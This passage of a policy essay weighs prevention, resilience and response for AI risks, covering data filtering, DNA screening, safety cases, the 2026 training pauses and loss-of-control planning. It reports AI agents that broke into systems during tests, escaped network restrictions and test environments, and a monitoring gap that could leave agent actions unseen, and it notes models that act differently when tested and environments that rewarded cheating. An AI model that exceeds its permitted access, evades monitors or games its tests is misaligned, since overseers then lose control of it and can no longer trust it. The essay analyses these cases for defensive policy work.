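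The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) found that the assessment was biased against unlikely but very harmful risks. It warned that scores for likelihood and impact could create false confidence about which risks should come first. Hilton's *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to the same inquiry adds that the assessment also handles risks badly when their likelihood is hard to estimate. These include many threats without warning signs, because the lack of signs makes their likelihood harder to estimate.

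Ranking a threat highly is not enough if planners overlook how it would become visible. Pandemic influenza topped the UK register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the preparations did not anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. Although the register was right to put a pandemic first, asking separately how doctors would find infected people might have exposed the gap in the plans.

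Mengesha and colleagues propose collecting very different scenarios, without estimating their likelihood, and asking what a government must be able to do in each and whether it could do so in time. In a small pilot, they rated 13 of 65 government capabilities and judged that a government could improvise only one of the 13 during a crisis. Each capability had at most two ratings, so they treat the results as illustrations. Their method also favors visible threats, because they chose scenarios with a clear trigger or tangible harm where possible. This makes it easier to say when a crisis starts, but it could leave out harms with no clear starting point.

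### Do visible incidents draw attention away from silent threats?

In the mid-2000s, a few years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government used 15 national emergency planning scenarios to decide which capabilities the country needed. Twelve of the scenarios involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this skewed the list of capabilities toward terrorism at the expense of other threats, and that the scenarios continued to influence planning long after the dangers had changed.

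The Lords committee found a similar tendency in Britain, where much of the government's time and money went on responding to emergencies such as floods and terrorism. Spending on frequent emergencies is reasonable, but a silent threat doesn't produce the emergency that would get it funded until it is too late for prevention.

Counts of AI incidents could have the same effect. The World Internet Conference cites an OECD database of AI incidents and hazards reported in the news, which had about 2,700 records for 2024, 4,600 for 2025 and another 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. The conference considers crime, false information and failures of critical systems the most pressing current concerns, partly on this evidence. But it warns that growth in media reports does not measure growth in actual incidents. A government that set its priorities by these reports would also give no weight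 to a flaw that nobody had found.

OpenAI's actions after the Hugging Face attack are more encouraging. The company kept many projects related to Astra or cybersecurity on hold until they could meet stricter security standards, as might be expected after a cyberattack. According to Free Press Journal, it also increased the computing power it uses to study how its systems reason and act, and began building in safeguards earlier in development. Those measures could help detect hidden goals and flaws as well as another break-in. OpenAI said the changes were not only a reaction to the attack, so it is hard to tell how much of this work the attack caused.

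None of these cases shows that a visible AI incident reduced the effort devoted to a silent threat. Showing that would require figures for what companies and governments spent on each before and after the incident, and attention to both can also grow at once. Saeri and colleagues collected their ratings before the break-ins of 2026, so repeating the survey with the same experts could provide a first test. If the experts raised only their probability for cyberattacks and left the others unchanged, the incidents would have added to their concern. If they also lowered their estimates for threats that had produced no incidents, without new evidence about those threats, the visible events would probably have drawn their attention away.

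## What can be prevented without a warning, and at what cost?

Even if planners rank a silent threat first, they will have no warning to act on, so they need measures that are already working before anyone suspects a particular person, model or event.

Many AI safeguards act only after a sign of trouble. Examples include a classifier that blocks suspicious requests, a monitor that pauses an agent, and a rule that adds protection after a worrying test. Staff can also turn these safeguards off. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI believes its normal safeguards would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but they were off for the test.

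Some preventive measures don't require a warning. Developers can leave hazardous material out of training data, restrict who can use a capability, limit what an agent can access, and require a written safety argument before training continues. DNA manufacturers can screen every order. People still have to anticipate the general type of danger, but they don't have to detect a particular case of it first.

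### Taking away knowledge or access

If a developer removes texts on dangerous viruses before training, the model never learns what they contain. This mainly defends against people who want help with a biological weapon. It matters most for open-weight models, which users can run unmonitored and retrain to stop refusing harmful requests.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text about biological threats. Filtering out this text took less than 1% of the computing power used for training and did not noticeably weaken the models' other abilities. The filtered models also resisted learning the missing material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats.

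The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, so filtering protects less when a model can use a search engine. These models were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Filtering is harder to apply to cyberattacks because the skills overlap so much with ordinary programming.

Restricting access leaves the ability in the model but limits who can use it. OpenAI first offered Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Everyone else gets a version that should refuse such work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, there would be a 59% chance that at least one in ten got past Astra's refusals, though OpenAI also uses classifiers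 and investigates suspicious accounts. Not releasing a model, as OpenAI has chosen with GPT-6.1 Astra, avoids relying on refusals.

Neither approach protects against a model that misbehaves inside the company. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* notes. Restrictions also lose value as competitors catch up, and Casper expects open-weight models to catch up in about six months.

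Much of the burden falls on legitimate users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt defensive security work and even long tasks unrelated to security. When Anthropic suspended its latest models, some security customers objected. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, said that access to Mythos did not necessarily need restricting yet, because understanding a flaw is very different from carrying out an attack with it. He acknowledged that later models might justify restrictions.

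### Screening DNA orders

Someone who has obtained dangerous instructions still needs the biological material. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening is a kind of detection, but it needs no prior warning of a plot because the companies apply it to every order. It also works whether or not the attacker had help from AI.

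Screening software can be updated, at least partly, to handle new methods. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins, without making any of them. Existing screening programs missed many of the new versions. After an update, they caught about 97% of those most likely to work.

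Gaps in screening coverage are a larger problem. In a test that Edison, Toner and Esvelt described in 2024, 36 of 38 providers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. An attacker needs only one provider to ship the DNA, so better software at the most careful companies adds little if others screen badly or not at all. Some laboratories can also make DNA on their own machines. A virus that nobody yet knows is dangerous, like the one in the Stealth scenario, may not resemble anything on the screening list.

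### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

*The Loss of Control Playbook* is about limiting the damage an AI system could do if it went wrong for any reason. It grades loss of control by severity and persistence, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict". It argues that society is moving towards a state of vulnerability, in which AI systems are capable of causing bounded or strict loss of control and a catalyst could trigger it at any time. The catalyst might be a malfunction or misalignment, in which a system pursues something its developers did not intend.

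Stix and colleagues propose three limits that do not depend on predicting the catalyst. *Deployment context* is where people use the system, *affordances* are the tools and connections it has there, and *permissions* are what it may do with them. A hospital worried about a hidden flaw could keep a model out of intensive care, disconnect it from drug pumps, and let it suggest prescriptions but not change them. If the flaw then appeared, staff would get bad advice but have a chance to reject it. Stix and colleagues call this approach "actionable today" because it does not require solving misalignment.

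The 2026 incidents support the idea that some threats can be prevented without a warning. Anthropic believes its four break-ins would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. All four prompts told the model it had no internet access, but none specified which systems it was allowed to attack. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, check the block before every test, and state limits as instructions.

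These limits fail if someone sets them up wrongly, as happened in all four cases. Anthropic found that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Two independent barriers that each fail once in 20 times would fail together only once in 400 times, but if one mistake can open both, they are no better than a single barrier.

Tight limits also make agents less useful. An agent that can't open a customer's files can't correct them, so a business has a reason to grant more access with each new task. Each of these decisions can look harmless, which is partly why Stix and colleagues expect the state of vulnerability to become more likely unless people intervene.

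### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Requiring one reverses the usual burden of proof, because training can't continue until the developer explains why the risk is acceptable, even if monitoring has found nothing wrong. This requirement therefore suits a model whose bad behaviour might be hard to see.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The documentation would ideally be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to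 make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They include tamper-proof records and limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested. They do not cover a model's use after training.

There is little evidence yet that safety cases make AI training safer. The September incident at OpenAI shows how one can fail. In its safety case, the company had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the agent got out through a gap in the network restrictions. An alert reached a reviewer, but the expected automatic stop did not happen. Staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, although OpenAI's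 new rule allowed 30 minutes.

A safety case can also become paperwork that nobody really questions. After a British Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers and that the people who prepared it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe. An AI developer could make the same mistake if the team that wants to finish a training run also writes the argument for continuing it.

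### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some work without knowing how dangerous it was to continue. They meant to prevent the next harmful event, but each pause followed an incident or a test result.

| Pause | Trigger | Length | Known cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Hugging Face attack and early test results for Astra | Two weeks | Delays to research; no figure in money | Over by 18 August |
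| OpenAI: its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning | The same | Until 28 August; start date unpublished | Delay to future versions of Astra | Restarted under new security rules |
| OpenAI: training, tests and tool use for its most capable models | Agent got past internet restrictions on 20 September | 11 days by OpenAI's count | One training run abandoned | Resumed on 1 October |
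| Anthropic: outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Three incidents disclosed on 30 July | "Several weeks" | Delayed tests; no figure in money | Resumed by 31 August |

OpenAI paused only part of its work over the summer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company first stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. It continued smaller training runs while the largest one was on hold. If that hold began after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, it lasted at most 39 days. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

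OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" from the security work but gave no total. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the model use it checks. With a fixed amount of computing power, the company could therefore run about 17% less monitored work. A two-week halt takes about 4% of a year. These percentages apply to different kinds of work, but they suggest that permanent safeguards could reduce the amount of work done by more than a short pause would.

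The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* repeats the company's figure of 11 days for the September pause. That figure counts from the incident, but OpenAI at first stopped only the affected run. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to stop the rest to 25 September, so most of the work may have stopped for only about six days.

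OpenAI used that time to have AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape their test environments and reach the live internet. No alarm had revealed these weaknesses, and OpenAI fixed them before it resumed training. It said in a statement that it had found no easy way for an agent to escape that would also have hidden the agent's activity from the company's monitors.

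The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an outside review by METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

By 18 November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

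Reuters reported that Anthropic's halt to outside cyber tests lasted "several weeks". By 31 August, Anthropic had also resumed most of its reinforcement learning, but some of the riskier environments (the practice tasks on which models train) were still on hold pending a manual review or an updated classifier.

In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for a month, which came closer to prevention without an incident. Its checks could not keep up with the number of new environments, and it had discovered some training mistakes. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, including tasks that were broken or rewarded cheating. More monitoring alone would not have fixed everything, because human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks as false positives.

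### Acting before the evidence is clear

A company can justify a pause more easily after an incident because it can point to something that went wrong. Governments have a harder choice when there has been no incident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers by a panel of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls this choice the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to interpret. A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people unprotected.

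The probability that a threat starts matters more here than it did in the choice between prevention and detection. In the earlier example, if the silent threat has a 10% chance of starting, halving that chance would be worth up to 4.8% of the loss a catastrophe would cause, but only up to 0.48% if the chance is 1%. It may be impossible to tell which probability is right.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a general rule of precaution cannot settle such questions, because there are risks on every side. Slow approval of new medicines protects patients from harmful drugs but leaves others without treatment. Giving up nuclear power avoids reactor accidents but may mean burning more coal. A rule that forbids any action that might cause serious harm also forbids many precautions. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they focus on some dangers, especially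 ones that come easily to mind, and neglect the rest.

Pausing AI work carries risks. During testing, Astra found two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. The agents that tested OpenAI's defences in September found another in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. A company that stopped all such work would leave flaws like these for someone else to find, possibly an attacker. A long halt could also delay life-saving medical research.

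Precaution is easier to defend if it applies only to severe and irreversible harm. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner sets three conditions for planning around the worst case: decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious choice would secure, and the other choices could lead to an unacceptable outcome. Sunstein has himself accepted a version of precaution for catastrophic risks, provided that people still consider its costs.

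The bank fraud fails Gardiner's test because the bank can estimate its losses and recover from them. Human extinction clearly satisfies the third condition. It is less clear that AI satisfies the second, since a patient who might be cured by an AI-designed drug cares a great deal about the gains. Critics of precaution can also describe a catastrophe that precaution could cause, such as a dictatorship gaining a permanent lead because democracies stopped developing AI. The philosopher Neil Manson similarly objected in 2002 that such reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, in which the mere possibility of an infinite loss determines the choice. Gardiner replies that the scenarios must also be realistic, which returns the debate to the evidence.

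*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues for much stronger precaution. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers extinction the likely result of current AI development. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually to use it for a halt that might last decades. The drawbacks they list include the slower arrival of AI's benefits and the difficulty of implementation. They rate the risks of misuse and lost control as much lower under this plan than under today's light regulation, but they rate the risk of a lasting bad regime as medium under both.

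Building the switch is easier to justify than using it. Governments that disagree about the danger could still want the ability to stop later, and they would give up little AI progress in the meantime. Filtering training data and blocking internet access during training are also easy to defend, because they are cheap and don't affect most useful work. Sunstein's objection is much stronger against a halt of several decades, where both the harm avoided and the benefits lost could be enormous.

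### Competitive pressure

A company that pauses alone may also lose ground to less careful rivals. Anthropic had promised to stop training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its capacity to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company withdrew this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers could set the pace and the world could become less safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

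An example with invented figures shows when this argument could hold. Suppose the first company to build a very powerful model causes a catastrophe with probability 5% if it is careful and 20% if it is careless. If the careful company has a 70% chance of finishing first, the total risk is 9.5%. Now suppose that pausing to improve safeguards lowers the careful company's risk to 3%. If the pause also cuts its chance of finishing first to 50%, the total risk rises to 11.5%. If the company had a longer lead, the pause might cut that chance only to 65%, and the total risk would fall to about 9%.

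The argument is also convenient for any company that wants to continue, because the company itself usually judges how large its lead is and how careless its rivals are. Several companies could each use the others as a reason not to stop. A two-week pause would use up about a twelfth of a six-month lead, so competition does not rule out every short pause. When President Trump rejected any slowdown in September, he told reporters that the United States was "leading China by a lot", but by Anthropic's reasoning a pause does the least harm when the lead is large.

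Anthropic paused part of its work in the summer despite the change of policy, but it did not publicise the pauses quickly. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, the company disclosed that it had paused riskier training for several weeks, and some of that training had still not resumed.

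Anthropic now says the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together. An agreement to do this would reduce the disadvantage of stopping first, but each company would need to know that its rivals had stopped too. Barnett and Scher list unanswered questions about how governments could check this, including which computing facilities they would have to monitor after a halt began. Without adequate monitoring, a developer could train a model in secret and gain the advantage the agreement was meant to prevent before anyone noticed.

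## When are response and resilience the better investment?

Most preventive measures depend on somebody having imagined the danger. Developers filter texts about viruses out of training data because they fear biological weapons, and they cut agents off from the internet because agents have already escaped. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, doubted that people can foresee most dangers. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he concluded that if we can't predict what will go wrong, we should usually build a general capacity to cope, which is the opposite of the lesson Bostrom later drew.

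### Two answers to poor foresight

Wildavsky called the two strategies anticipation and resilience. Banning a risky drug is anticipation, because it tries to prevent a particular harm. A drug industry that can invent treatments for new diseases is a form of resilience, because it helps against diseases nobody has heard of yet. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay about the book, quotes his contrast between "trial and error" and "trial without error". People who demand trial without error lose the chance to learn from mistakes, and may also lose wealth, which protects people in many ways at once. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, summarises this point in *Risks in the Modern World*: richer people eat better and see doctors more often, so an expensive safety rule can cause deaths as well as prevent them.

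General preparation can reduce losses more than prevention when planners can't name every threat, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a country faces ten threats, each with an expected loss of 1 unit a year, and planners can name only four of them. Halving the chance of those four saves 2 units a year. Preparation that reduces the damage from all ten by 30% saves 3, although it reduces the expected loss from each named threat by less. But if three of the ten would leave no society able to recover, preparation doesn't reduce the loss from those three and saves only 2.1.

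Wildavsky accepted that exception. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Bostrom's argument is about disasters of this kind, so he and Wildavsky can both be right. People still disagree about how many AI threats are of this kind and whether anyone can identify and block them.

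| | People could survive the harm and recover | People could not recover |
|---|---|---|
| They can name the threat and block it | Whichever of prevention and resilience costs less, as with the bank fraud | Prevention, as with an order for the DNA of a known and extremely dangerous virus |
| They cannot | Resilience, as with a hidden flaw that no test can find | General caution, or work that would make the harm survivable |

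### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They also doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events or precise models to base an estimate on. They conclude that governments should prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if the forecasts behind them are wrong.

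"AI as Normal Technology" argues that safeguards inside a model are unlikely to stop misuse, because a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training don't depend on the model knowing this, and they also protect people from fraud committed without AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that confining powerful AI to a few companies creates single points of failure. This applies to the hidden flaw. If every hospital uses the same model, and that model has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, there is a 1% chance that every hospital loses its AI at once. If the hospitals divide evenly among five models with independent 1% risks, the average number of hospitals that lose their AI stays the same, but the chance that all five models fail on the same day is one in ten billion. When one model fails,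 hospitals using the others can usually take the affected patients. Using several models helps even if nobody finds a flaw in advance, though the real advantage would be smaller than in this example because companies train their models on similar data and may share flaws.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals into four groups. Three groups should help however AI develops: protecting institutions such as the free press, building technical expertise in government, and adding specific defences such as early-warning systems and whistleblower protections. The fourth includes open-weight models and more competition, which would spread defensive tools but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue this group cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course would be hard with open-weight models, since nobody can recall published weights.

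Their idea of resilience covers not only withstanding harm and recovering from it, but also measures that prevent attacks, such as screening DNA orders. Some of the disagreement between supporters of prevention and supporters of resilience is therefore about which measures to call resilience.

The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI's gradual effects do not show that it resembles earlier technologies. It adds that the policy advice of those who see AI as normal may still be right, but because AI is unusual and defenders cannot safely slow down while attackers advance. The writer Derek Thompson accepts that AI has changed the economy slowly, but argues that it gains dangerous abilities even its developers did not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary restrictions on what companies release.

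Narayanan and Kapoor answer Thompson in a 2026 Knight Institute follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI, but argue that the outcome depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools for free, but defenders gained from them because they had better access to their own systems. The early internet was less reassuring, because for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks unless governments invest in their defences.

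Narayanan and Kapoor's answer on misaligned AI is weaker. They argued in 2025 that an AI system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, so a system that misread its instructions would fail early. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test and held no position of trust. A model that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested could also pass the early stages. However, Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own security system, the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The Australian government did not have the same success with the Medicare portal.

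### Adapting society to AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to look for such defences. It describes five steps in which someone develops an AI capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it harmfully, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Most work on risks from advanced AI targets the first two steps, by changing the model or limiting who can use it. Adaptation takes those two steps as given and targets the other three.

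| Type of adaptation | What it does | Against targeted phishing emails | Against attacks on critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes harmful use harder or more costly | Keep staff contact details private | International agreements on bringing attackers to justice |
| Defence | Stops the use from causing the initial harm | Train staff and flag suspicious messages | Better cyber defences and shared information about threats |
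| Remedy | Limits the damage after the initial harm | Mix false documents with the real ones | Spare capacity, rapid repair and compensation |

They compare this with climate policy, where countries cut emissions but also adapt to the warming that happens anyway. They cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. They think AI needs adaptation too, partly because training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required, and a regulator trying to control that level of ability would have had to supervise all of them.

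Some forms of adaptation work without any warning, but many begin only when somebody discovers the harm. Private contact details and trained staff protect a company whether or not anyone suspects an attack, and spare capacity protects a power grid in the same way. For election manipulation, however, Bernardi and colleagues suggest investigations and, in extreme cases, a new vote, and neither will happen if nobody notices the manipulation. They present their examples as an aid to brainstorming and make no claim about how well each measure would work.

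### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner considers how long society has to adapt. She points out that the best model of the day costs more and more to train, while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a powerful gaming chip within a couple of years. A permanent ban on a dangerous ability would therefore have to cover more people every year. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of soil.

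She instead proposes using the *adaptation buffer*, her term for the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

Current estimates put the buffer at a few months. Edwards and Emberson, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), estimate an overall lag of about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), found that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Casper's estimate of about six months is within that range. He also told the Harvard Gazette that retraining an open model to remove its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars at most, so attackers hardly have to wait once a model is released.

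Four to seven months is long enough to fix a known software flaw, which takes a median of 32 days for internet-facing devices. It is too short for much larger jobs. Suppose power companies need a year to secure their control systems against a new kind of attack. They would have to start eight months before the first closed model can carry out the attack if the lag is four months, or five months before if the lag is seven.

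Toner suggests lengthening the buffer at both ends. Forecasts and tests can show earlier that a capability is coming, and developers can delay its spread by keeping the newest models closed for a time. OpenAI's announcement that Astra might reach the Critical level gave defenders nearly four weeks' notice before the release, but the power companies need eight months.

A delay is valuable only if people use it to prepare. If nobody secures the power grid during a six-month restriction, the attack may come six months later and do the same damage. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue in their follow-up that if restrictions can delay a threat by only a few months, governments should use those months to build resilience. Short-term prevention and resilience therefore work better together than either does alone.

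The buffer can also disappear. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta made it available to researchers. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She also doubts that adaptation would protect people from an AI that escaped human control. Such a system could cause harm while only its developer had a copy.

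### Regaining control of an AI system

Gruetzemacher's framework is meant for cases where regaining control would be impossible. No response can help in those cases, so the only useful work is done beforehand. For example, Gruetzemacher proposes robots that stop working unless people regularly renew their authorisation, with the check built into the hardware so that software cannot bypass it.

Where regaining control would be extremely costly but still possible, he separates accidental cases from adversarial ones. In an accidental case, such as many AI agents competing for resources faster than people can follow, separating the agents stops the problem, so automatic circuit-breakers are suitable. In an adversarial case, the AI system works against the people trying to stop it, so officials escalate step by step. They keep each measure in place until they have verified that the danger is over,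 because a contained system might start again when they restore power or networks.

| Class | How far containment goes | Adversarial case | Accidental case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system | Automatic stop switches, required human approval |
| 1 | Significant limits on critical infrastructure | Shut down networks and computing | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, national networks split into sections |
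| 2 | Widespread infrastructure shutdown | Cut power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries |

A Class 2 response could interrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would therefore take each step only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the step itself would cause. Officials will rarely be certain that the danger is real, so they also have to consider its probability. Suppose a shutdown causes 20 units of damage and reliably prevents a catastrophe that would cause 100. The shutdown is worthwhile on average if the danger has more than a 20% chance of being real. If stored food and backup power reduce the shutdown's damage to 5 units, that threshold falls to 5%.

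Resilience can therefore make response faster, because officials who need less certainty can act earlier, perhaps before the point of no return. But acting on less certainty also means more false alarms. If officials ordered shutdowns at a 5% chance of real danger, 19 out of 20 would be unnecessary. For this reason, Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic triggers for Class 2 measures. He wants very high confidence and approval at the highest political level. Both take time, so decisions could be slowest for the fastest and most dangerous incidents.

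Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection and verification, so it can't show whether a response would begin in time. It also barely covers international cooperation, which responding to an incident in several countries would require. He considers resilience politically easier than slowing AI development, because nobody has to give up a model. But he writes that no government has acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe, so an uncontroversial measure can still go unfunded.

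In October 2025, RAND researchers published *The case for AI loss of control response planning and an outline to get started*. According to Gruetzemacher, they argue that this planning is urgent and focus on the institutions and rules a government needs before it can respond.

### China's four phases

China can build on the emergency system it already uses for natural disasters, serious accidents and disease outbreaks. In February 2025, China's National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A national standards committee, TC260, applied the system's four phases to generative AI in guidelines issued that September. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) suggests measures for each phase.

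| Phase | Aim | Suggested measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Make emergencies less likely and plan for them | Safeguards tied to capability thresholds, direct lines between developers and officials |
| Monitoring and early warning | Detect an emergency as early as possible | Regular capability tests, monitoring for suspicious requests and for AI systems that copy themselves |
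| Response and rescue | Contain the emergency and limit harm | Suspend or restrict the model, inform the authorities |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Learn from what happened | Investigations without blame, rehearsals based on past incidents |

Half of this emergency system consists of measures taken before an emergency. Zhang and colleagues also focus mostly on that stage, and compare their approach to prioritizing fire-resistant building codes over fire escapes. They find that China's current rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and they want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks.

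The response measures have been used only in smaller incidents. In early 2026, Chinese regulators restricted the use of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, in state-owned companies and government agencies because of data security concerns. Google paused Gemini's ability to create images of people in February 2024 after problems with its output. In both cases, people could see the problem and knew which system to restrict, so neither case shows how well a government would cope with an AI system that hid its activity or had spread to many machines.

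### Why response has to come before the warning

A pilot by Mengesha and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a government would need to have ready. It covers loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each threat, they chose three yes-or-no features and looked for a scenario to fit every combination. For loss of control, the features were whether access to the AI was concentrated, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself. Across the four threats, this produced just under 30 scenarios.

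They defined a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI system already in use. For each scenario, they asked whether the response called for the capability, whether a competent government could assemble it in time without preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rated its effectiveness and side effects.

Of the 13 capabilities rated, 12 generally needed preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. Health services and cybersecurity agencies already exist and could do part of the work, but no comparable institution handles loss of control.

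Some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them, so a government missing one of the 12 would fail. If a government had all 12 and each worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work together only 28% of the time. If each worked 99% of the time, that would rise to 89%. Even if people detected such a threat in time in 90% of cases, a response that worked 28% of the time would leave about three-quarters of the risk.

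The pilot relied on few ratings, and it assumed a generally competent government rather than examining a real government's capabilities. The method doesn't specify how much to spend on each capability, or when.

Its main finding is still plausible, because building a capability may take longer than the response window. The bank in the opening example had 30 days to stop the fraud and did so in six. If it had first needed two months to hire and train a fraud team, it would have failed despite noticing the fraud on day 4. A government that prefers to wait and respond therefore has to spend money in advance, just as it would for prevention. The advantage is that it doesn't have to know which threat will come. In the pilot, bringing institutions together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities.

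But coordinating institutions was rarely enough to end a crisis. When the team counted only capabilities that could decisively change the outcome without severe side effects, coordination qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%. A government that bought only the cheap and widely useful capabilities would be better organised but might still be unable to stop the AI.

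Narayanan and Kapoor say governments put off building resilience because it requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. They think decades of added procedures have left the US government bad at providing all three. Restricting a few AI companies looks easier because the president can do it alone.

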